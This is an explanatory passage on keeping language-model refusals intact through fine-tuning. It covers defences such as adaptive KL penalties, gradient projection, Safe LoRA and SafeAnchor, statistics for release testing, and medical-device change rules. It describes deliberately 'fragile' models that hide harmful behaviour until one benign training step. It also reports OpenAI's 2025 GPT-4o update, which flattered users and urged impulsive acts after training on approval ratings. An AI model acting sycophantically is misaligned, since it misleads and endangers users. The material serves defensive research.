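A fixed KL penalty restrains every example equally. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, make it stronger for examples that look dangerous:

loss = (1 − β) × (task loss) + β × KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8s

The KL term measures divergence from the original model on the training examples, and s is a risk score between 0 and 1. A batch with a score of 0.05 gets a β of 0.14, so the model learns with little constraint. A score of 0.95 raises β to 0.86, so the model changes little.

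One version gets the score from a simple classifier that reads the original model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. It adds almost no training time but, without caching, doubles the memory needed. Another version has a second language model judge the answers, which takes about 18% longer.

The method works well when a small part of the data is harmful. Goel and colleagues trained five models on Alpaca examples mixed with 1% to 9% harmful ones. Attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time after ordinary training and 1% to 9% of the time with the adaptive penalty. But when all the data were harmful, the adaptive penalty did about as well as a fixed one. Attack success rates for two models were 6.7% and 9.1% with the adaptive penalty, and 6.7% and 9.3% with β fixed at 0.9. This makes sense because high risk scores keep β near its maximum throughout training.

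Harmless data should keep β near its minimum, where the model gets little protection. The table shows the results after Goel and colleagues trained the models on school maths problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success before | After ordinary training | After adaptive training | Maths accuracy before | After adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1.4 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 86.7 | 69.6 |
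| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.3 | 12.3 | 2.7 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.0 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 72.6 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.1 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 89.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.7 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 64.7 | 70.2 |

The two Llama models were considerably safer than after ordinary training, but the two Qwen models were barely safer. The risk score is designed to recognize harmful requests, so it can miss maths problems that weaken refusals. The classifier may also give high scores to legitimate questions about lethal doses, and the penalty would then slow learning on the answers the pharmacy most needs.

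### Removing part of the gradient

Other defences restrict the direction of each step. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that refusals depend on, engineers can replace the task gradient g with

g − VVᵀg

This removes all movement along those directions, at least at first. Suppose the only sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, 1). Their inner product is 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the sensitive direction. Some versions, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, remove only the part of the gradient that conflicts with safety.

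Projecting at every step would also stop a run from gradually turning towards these directions, provided the directions stayed the same. But an optimizer such as AdamW can undo some of the protection because it rescales each weight's step separately. Its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so in the example it would turn (0.8, −0.6) into a step proportional to (1, −1), which is no longer perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8).

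The projection also blocks some of the new learning if refusals and useful skills share directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments suggest.

### Changing the coordinates before freezing

Freezing the individual weights that matter most to safety is less effective than it sounds, because refusals may depend on combinations of many weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, therefore rewrite each weight matrix in new coordinates before freezing anything. Their method, WSR-Tune, has four steps:

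1. Run harmful requests and refusals through the model and record the inputs to each layer in a matrix H.
2. Find the main directions of these inputs by decomposing HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights W as W̃ = WU. This changes how the weights are written down, not what the layer computes.
4. Freeze the entries of W̃ with the largest gradients on the safety examples and train the rest.

Suppose a layer outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and the input is always (1,1) when the model refuses. Refusals then depend on w₁ + w₂. A new task requires the input (0,1) to give 1.5 instead of 1. If engineers freeze w₁, training raises w₂ to 1.5, and the output for refusals rises from 2 to 2.5.

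In the new coordinates, one number is proportional to w₁ + w₂ and the other to w₁ − w₂. Freezing the first and training the second gives the weights (0.5, 1.5), which produce 1.5 for the new task and still produce 2 for refusals. But the output for (1,0) falls from 1 to 0.5, so protecting refusals has moved the damage to that input.

Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of freezing on a safety-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using direct harmful requests and three methods of disguising them. After training on a new task with nothing frozen, the average attack success rate was 53.8%. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered it to 34.0%, and freezing 50% to 18.4%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7%. The change of coordinates helped, but the model still answered about one harmful request in seven. The new coordinates come only from safety examples, so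 some of the main directions may also be common in ordinary text.

### Repairing a finished update

Engineers who receive a finished adapter can't change how its developer trained it. Safe LoRA instead projects the adapter's update onto directions associated with alignment. In its simplest form, such a projection replaces the update ΔW with

ΔW′ = VVᵀΔW

where the columns of V are now the alignment directions. This is almost the opposite of gradient projection, which blocks movement along safety directions, whereas Safe LoRA keeps only movement along alignment directions. But this doesn't guarantee safety, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of past alignment carried harmful changes as well as useful ones.

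RESTA adds a safety vector to the updated weights θ:

θ′ = θ + λ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

The bracket is the difference between a safer and a less safe version of a model, and λ sets how much of it to add. Adding it takes little compute. But when Arazzi and colleagues compared adapters trained with and without safety examples, the corrections for different subjects pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. This suggests that a correction learned from one adapter may not work on another. It doesn't prove that medicine and law need different kinds of safety, because different weight changes can have similar effects.

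Their alternative, NeWTral, is a neural network that translates the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safer one. They train it on pairs of adapters for the same subject, one with safety examples and one without, to make

T(unsafe adapter) ≈ safe adapter

The engineer who later repairs a new adapter needs no training data. Across eight subjects and models of up to 72 billion parameters, NeWTral reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the adapters' domain knowledge, by the paper's measure. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered attack success much further, to 1.4%, so translation makes most sense when nobody can repeat the training. NeWTral also needs a separate translator for each base model. As in the earlier comparison, the base models had no refusal behavior, so NeWTral was adding refusals that the adapters had never learned.

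If some safety data are available, a short repair run is simpler. Engineers continue training for a few steps on

(loss on the new task) + β × (loss on safety examples)

Ten safety examples were enough to undo the damage from the 100 Alpaca examples. The loss still includes the new task so that the model doesn't forget it.

### Several updates in a row

The pharmacy company may need to update its assistant many times, and small losses of safety can add up. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine gradient projection, a KL penalty and repair runs to prevent this. For each new subject, their method does the following:

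1. Use 500 examples, including both refusals and helpful answers, to estimate Fisher information for the LoRA weights. Keep the directions that account for 90% of it, about eight per layer.
2. Train on the new subject while removing those directions from the task gradient, less strictly in layers where safety seems less sensitive. Add a small KL penalty on the 500 examples.
3. Test the model on 200 other harmful requests. If it refuses less than 95% as often as the original model did, run 200 repair steps.
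4. Estimate the sensitive directions again and merge them with the old ones.

The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. The table gives a safety score that averages the refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias on a scale from 0 to 100. SafeGrad is an earlier gradient projection method.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
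|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After training on three subjects, SafeAnchor averaged 61.4 on those subjects, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Safe LoRA did worse than SafeAnchor on both safety (61.3) and the subjects (57.8). Changing the order of the first three subjects made little difference.

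Most of SafeAnchor's benefit came from the projection. Strict projection alone raised the safety score after training on three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered the subject score by 4.4 points. Relaxing it in less sensitive layers recovered much of that loss and, oddly, raised the safety score further, to 82.4. The sensitive directions drifted during training, and when the full method kept using the original ones, its safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2.

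The safety score makes these results hard to interpret. Refusals count for only a third of it, so a model that lost every refusal but was otherwise unchanged would still score at least 58. Ordinary LoRA's score of 24.9 therefore requires a large fall in truthfulness, a large rise in bias, or both. The starting score of 91.4 is also surprisingly high. Even if the results for refusals and bias were perfect, the truthfulness score would have to be about 74, while the newer models that Bach and colleagues retrained scored between 38 and 50 on the same benchmark. The two research groups may have scored the benchmark differently.

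Guo, Wu and Yiu describe the trigger for repair as a fall in the refusal rate, but they calculate its threshold of 86.8 from the combined safety score. If the method had used that score, every run should have ended above the threshold. The average after three subjects was 85.2, so the method may not have used the combined score.

A separate test measured refusals alone, after a brief automated search for text that would make the model comply. After training on three subjects, the model refused 78.4% of harmful requests with SafeAnchor, 54.6% with SafeGrad and 31.2% with ordinary LoRA. This is better evidence that SafeAnchor protects refusals. But SafeAnchor only slowed the loss of safety, since its safety score still fell by about two points with each new subject.

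### Can better training avoid the trade-off?

Goel and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training objectives that don't adapt to risk, and is not fundamental. The results of Zhang and colleagues look less hopeful, because longer training weakened all four defences they tested on three models. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the Llama model trained on database queries. DeepAlign is a defence that focuses on the first tokens of the reply.

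| Method | Before training | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| SafeTune | 1.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Lisa | 1.5 | 14.8 | 21.2 | 32.4 |
| BackdoorAlign | 1.5 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| DeepAlign | 1.5 | 10.8 | 16.0 | 25.0 |

With DeepAlign, the attack success rate after 20 passes was still lower than after 5 passes of ordinary training, so the defences delayed the loss of safety. But from 5 passes onward, attack success kept rising for every defence, model and dataset in the comparison, and after 20 passes every model was less safe than before training. Twenty passes through tens of thousands of queries is a lot of training, and a company could often stop earlier.

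The two papers disagree less than it seems. All four defences use a fixed balance between safety and the new task, so their failure is consistent with the claim that fixed objectives cause the problem. Zhang and colleagues also criticize using a fixed balance. They instead change the direction of each update, and report that this preserves nearly all of the original safety even in long training runs.

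The experiments by Goel and colleagues don't show that adaptive penalties remove the trade-off between safety and performance. Four of their five models became worse at maths after training on maths, so those runs can't show that a model can gain a skill without losing safety. The fifth, the smaller Qwen model, gained 5.5 points in maths, but the success rate of attacks on it rose from 8.7% to 13.3%. When the training data contained a few harmful examples, the adaptive penalty greatly improved safety, but in 21 of 25 comparisons the models followed ordinary instructions slightly less well than after standard training.

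Whether a trade-off is avoidable probably depends on the task. Suppose a new task requires two weights, a and b, to sum to 1, while refusals require b to stay at 0. Setting a to 1 satisfies both, and a good method could find that solution. But if only b affects the new task, the two goals conflict. With squared-error losses weighted 90% on the task and 10% on safety, training ends at b = 0.9. Weighting safety more heavily would protect refusals better, but the model would learn the task less well.

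The pharmacy assistant can probably learn the names of new drugs without affecting its refusals. But no training method can make it answer a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose and refuse the same question from a poisoner, unless it also has information about who is asking.

The defences have faced very different tests, so their attack success rates are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Requirements | Test conditions |
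|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples | Refusal examples and a suitable α | Harmful data, maths and database queries for up to 20 passes; base models without refusals |
| Selecting examples by gradient size | A gradient for each candidate example; 1.5 times the training time | Harmless data, four tasks in a row |
| Adaptive penalty | A risk classifier or judge, and the original model's outputs | Harmful, mixed and harmless data, one update at a time |
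| Gradient projection (SafeGrad) | Safety examples for each update | Harmless data, five subjects in a row |
| WSR-Tune | Refusal examples and access to the weights | One new task, then direct and disguised harmful requests |
| Safe LoRA | The finished adapter and a set of alignment directions | Harmless data, three subjects in a row |
| NeWTral | Pairs of safe and unsafe adapters for each base model | Adapters for eight subjects on base models without refusals; 14 public adapters |
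| SafeAnchor | 500 safety examples and 200 test requests | Harmless data, five subjects in a row; a brief automated attack after three |

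## Testing the updated model

No method described so far guarantees that an update leaves the rest of a network's behaviour unchanged, so engineers have to test each updated model against the old one before they release it. For this comparison, they keep an exact copy of the old weights, any instructions placed before each conversation, the settings for generating answers, and any thresholds applied to the outputs. If the instructions, settings or thresholds differ between the two tests, the effect could look like an effect of retraining.

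### What to test

Both models should take four kinds of test.

| Test | Tumour classifier | Pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Target data | New scans, from the new scanner | Pharmacists' questions, including reworded ones |
| Source data | Scans from the old scanner, with extra examples of rare tumours | Questions the old assistant answered well |
| Unrelated abilities | Organs and diseases the update didn't concern | General knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions |
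| Safety | Missed aggressive tumours, badly wrong probabilities | Harmful requests, legitimate questions that resemble them, honesty, innocent open-ended questions |

The legitimate questions are there because an assistant that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. The innocent questions can reveal emergent misalignment, which a refusal test would miss. A good locality score doesn't replace any of these tests.

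The updated model's answer can differ from the old model's without being worse. If doctors have changed their definition of a tumour, someone has to relabel the old scans before counting the updated model's disagreements with the old classifier as errors.

The engineers also need a final test set that they haven't used for training or for choosing between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions that are all 90% accurate and test each on 200 scans. If the versions make independent errors, the highest score will typically be about 94% by chance. The version with that score would get about 90% on fresh scans.

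### Items that get worse

Average scores can hide a lot of damage. Suppose the old and updated classifiers read the same 1,000 scans.

| | Updated model right | Updated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The update corrects the model's predictions on 60 of the 1,000 scans and introduces errors on 50, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. The 50 new errors, 5% of all scans, are negative flips, which are items that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 90.

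Negative flips matter most when they have something in common. Suppose 20 of the scans show a rare tumour, and the old classifier recognized 18 of them while the new one recognizes 6. At least 12 of the 50 negative flips are then scans of this tumour, but overall accuracy is still 91%. Radiologists who had learned to rely on the classifier for this tumour could not tell from the overall accuracy that it had become worse at recognizing it.

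The comparison also shows that the evidence for an improvement is weak. If the update made no real difference to accuracy, the 110 scans whose results changed would split about evenly, typically with 50 to 60 repaired, so the observed split of 60 repaired and 50 broken could easily be chance. Repairing 10 scans and breaking none would have raised accuracy by the same amount, but a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 500 tests.

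Some flips in a language model's answers come from randomness in how it generates them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If engineers test it twice without changing it, about 90 answers will go from right to wrong and about 90 from wrong to right. Engineers can measure this background rate by running the old model twice, then check whether the update produced more negative flips than that.

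### How much a clean safety test shows

Suppose the updated pharmacy assistant refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true rate of unsafe answers is p, and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates of unsafe answers above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the assistant would give about 100 unsafe answers to 10,000 similar requests.

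| Harmful requests, all refused | Highest unsafe rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large tests, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of requests, but it holds only if the requests are independent and resemble the ones the model will receive. Three hundred prompts made by rewording 30 requests ten times each could provide little more information than the original 30. An attacker also keeps trying until something works, rather than choosing requests at random. If the assistant answers a particular harmful request 20% of the time, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer.

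The result also depends on how many unsafe answers the judge model catches. If it catches only 80% of them, finding none in 300 requests is consistent with a true unsafe rate of about 1.2%.

### The same training, different scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score depends on details that most researchers would ignore. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the training examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with some further runs, this produced 150 trained copies. They tested the copies on 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories,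 and defined harmfulness as the share of requests a model fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes on the same data with the same settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Every model got the same requests, so the choice of requests can't explain the difference. Fraser and colleagues attribute it to the seed, but the models also generated answers with some randomness, which probably added to the spread.

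Randomness makes even a single trained model's score vary between tests. When the researchers tested the same copy five times, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Given the same prompt, one copy refused to insult international students in one run and produced racist abuse in another.

Other choices had less consistent effects. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes answers more random, increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models. But the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher testing one model at each setting could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

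A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a Llama model gave a harmless remark about the economy and a Mistral model gave a list of crude abuse, but both answers counted as fulfilling the request. Fraser and colleagues recommend rating the severity of answers as well as counting refusals.

Training still made every one of the small open models more harmful than the original, so the variation doesn't cast doubt on the direction of the effect. It is less clear how much safety they had to lose, because the paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the versions released without instruction training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about noisy measurements than about how many refusals an assistant would lose. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini, harmfulness fell after training. Fraser and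 colleagues suspect that OpenAI had built extra safety measures into its fine-tuning service.

If two defences differ by a few percentage points and each was trained only once, the difference may be noise. Fraser and colleagues recommend doing several runs to support any claim that one model or defence is safer than another, and testing at every setting a user can choose.

A company releasing an assistant releases one particular set of weights, so it needs to test those exact weights several times but doesn't need to know how other seeds would have turned out. If it trains again with the same data and settings, the old score doesn't apply to the new weights. If it trains five versions and picks the one that scored safest, it should test that version again on new requests, since part of its lead was probably luck.

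### Why the next update needs its own test

Even a perfect test of a model's current outputs can't guarantee how the model will behave after another update, because two sets of weights can produce identical outputs but behave differently after the same training step. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* for any test that uses only inputs and outputs, however many inputs it covers.

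A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. The weights (1,2) and (0.5,4) both give 2x, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. If we train each model for one step on the input 1 with a target of 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, both have an error of 1, so a rises by 0.1 × b and b rises by 0.1 × a.

| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
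|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2x | (1.2, 2.1) | 2.52x |
| (0.5, 4) | 2x | (0.9, 4.05) | 3.645x |

The interference formula from the first section explains the difference, because the inner product of gradients, here a² + b², is 5 for the first pair and 16.25 for the second. Depending on the pair chosen to compute 2x, the output for x = 1 after the step could be any number from 2.42 upwards.

Bakman and colleagues' proof uses matrices instead of single numbers. If part of a network computes W₂W₁x, then for any invertible matrix A,

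(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The gradients can differ even when the outputs are the same. Under mild conditions, and with enough hidden units, A can be chosen so that a single gradient step on a given set of examples makes the network produce a given forbidden answer, even if the examples are harmless and unrelated to that answer. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can provably grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

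Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two language models to show that such models can behave this way. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench before and after one gradient step on ordinary data.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
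| Llama, 3 billion, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one, so a company choosing by this score would have picked the wrong model.

These results prove only that such models can exist. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one, and the two ordinary models in the table changed far less after one step. Unlike the models in the proof, the fragile language models didn't match the ordinary ones' outputs exactly, so a broad enough test might have told them apart.

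A pharmacy company that retrains a supplier's model can no longer rely on the supplier's safety scores. It could retrain and test a trial copy first, but the trial data would have to resemble the data for the real update, because a trial on school maths would have made the fragile models look fairly safe. Access to the weights can also help. In the two-weight example, anyone who can compute the gradients can see the difference between 5 and 16.25 without training either model.

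### An update that passed its tests

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

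The update's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, had generally looked good. The safety evaluations focused on harm that malicious users could do directly and on the model's answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to it said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and they didn't mention sycophancy.

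None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The scores were good, but testers had vague doubts. The company chose to rely on the scores, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial had another weakness. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures in such trials. A model trained to win approval would likely score well on that measure, whether or not its answers were good for people.

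OpenAI initially said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but that together may have weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Outsiders can't check this explanation. If it is right, testing each change separately wasn't enough, and engineers who combine a new adapter, a new set of documents and a new system prompt should test the combination too.

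OpenAI did have a good way to reverse the update. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this without knowing the cause of the problem, which it was still investigating when it published its account.

### Deciding in advance what blocks a release

OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measured scores look good. Such rules are easier to apply if engineers write them down before seeing any results. The rules for the two running cases might look like this.

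| Test | Examples of results that block release |
|---|---|
| Target data | No clear gain over the old model |
| Source data | Negative flips concentrated in one kind of tumour; a possible fall in accuracy larger than the agreed limit |
| Unrelated abilities | A fall larger than the variation between repeated tests of the old model |
| Safety | More unsafe answers than the agreed limit; a new unsafe answer that could cause serious harm; many more refusals of legitimate questions |
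| Expert review | A concern that nobody has resolved |

An update should pass only if the test rules out damage beyond the limits. In the example with 1,000 scans, accuracy rose by 1 point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a gain of about 3. If the hospital would accept a fall of at most half a point, this update would not pass, and the engineers would need more scans. Without this rule, almost any update would pass a very small test, because such a test would rarely detect a statistically significant fall.

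The engineers also need rules for withdrawing an update after release. Suppose the old classifier missed 5% of tumours, and the hospital will withdraw the new one if it misses 10 or more of the next 100 confirmed tumours. If the new classifier is as good as the old one, the hospital has about a 3% chance of withdrawing it by mistake. If the new one misses 15% of tumours, the chance of withdrawing it is about 94%. But if 10% of scans show tumours, the hospital would have to read about 1,000 scans to find 100 tumours. Someone also has to check scans that the classifier labels healthy, or the hospital won't find the missed tumours in time.

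Restoring the old weights doesn't always make the service safe again. If the hospital's update fails, it can go back to using the old classifier on scans from the old scanner, but radiologists may have to read the new scanner's images without it.

### Official rules for planned changes

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a device significantly. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve specified future changes in advance. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the maker can then make these changes without a new application, but only if it follows the plan exactly. Any other change that needs permission still requires an application.

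FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan for a device that uses AI:

1. A description of the planned changes and their limits.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance recommends the same contents. The recommendations aren't binding, but the law requires a planned change to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's examples of changes that may suit a plan include support for a new make or model of scanner, so the maker of the hospital's tumour classifier could prepare for a new scanner before any hospital bought one.

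The testing protocol closely matches the procedure above. The maker sets its acceptance criteria in advance, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and explains how it chose the sample size. It also explains how it will check high-risk groups of patients and ensure that, for example, finding more tumours doesn't cause too many false alarms. If the device fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and withhold the change.

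When a maker retrains only some parts of a device, the FDA asks the maker how it will ensure that other functions are unaffected. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If each update were allowed to lose 1 percentage point of accuracy relative to the one before, five updates could lose 5 points and still pass every comparison with the latest version. Comparing with the original would show the total loss.

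In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published similar principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They likewise call for tests of requirements that the change isn't meant to affect but might. They recommend quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful acceptance criteria, and a mechanism that prevents the release of any change that doesn't meet them. These principles aren't regulations, and some countries don't accept such plans. Neither the FDA nor the IMDRF sets a general limit on negative flips or a minimum number of test cases, so each maker has to propose and justify its own.

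It is less clear how such plans would work for a language assistant that counts as a medical device. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). These devices can change through their prompts, guardrails or document searches, as well as through the underlying model (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That monitoring might have to cover the underlying general-purpose model as well as the maker's own (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper isn't draft guidance and sets no requirements, and the FDA is taking comments on it until October 19, 2026.
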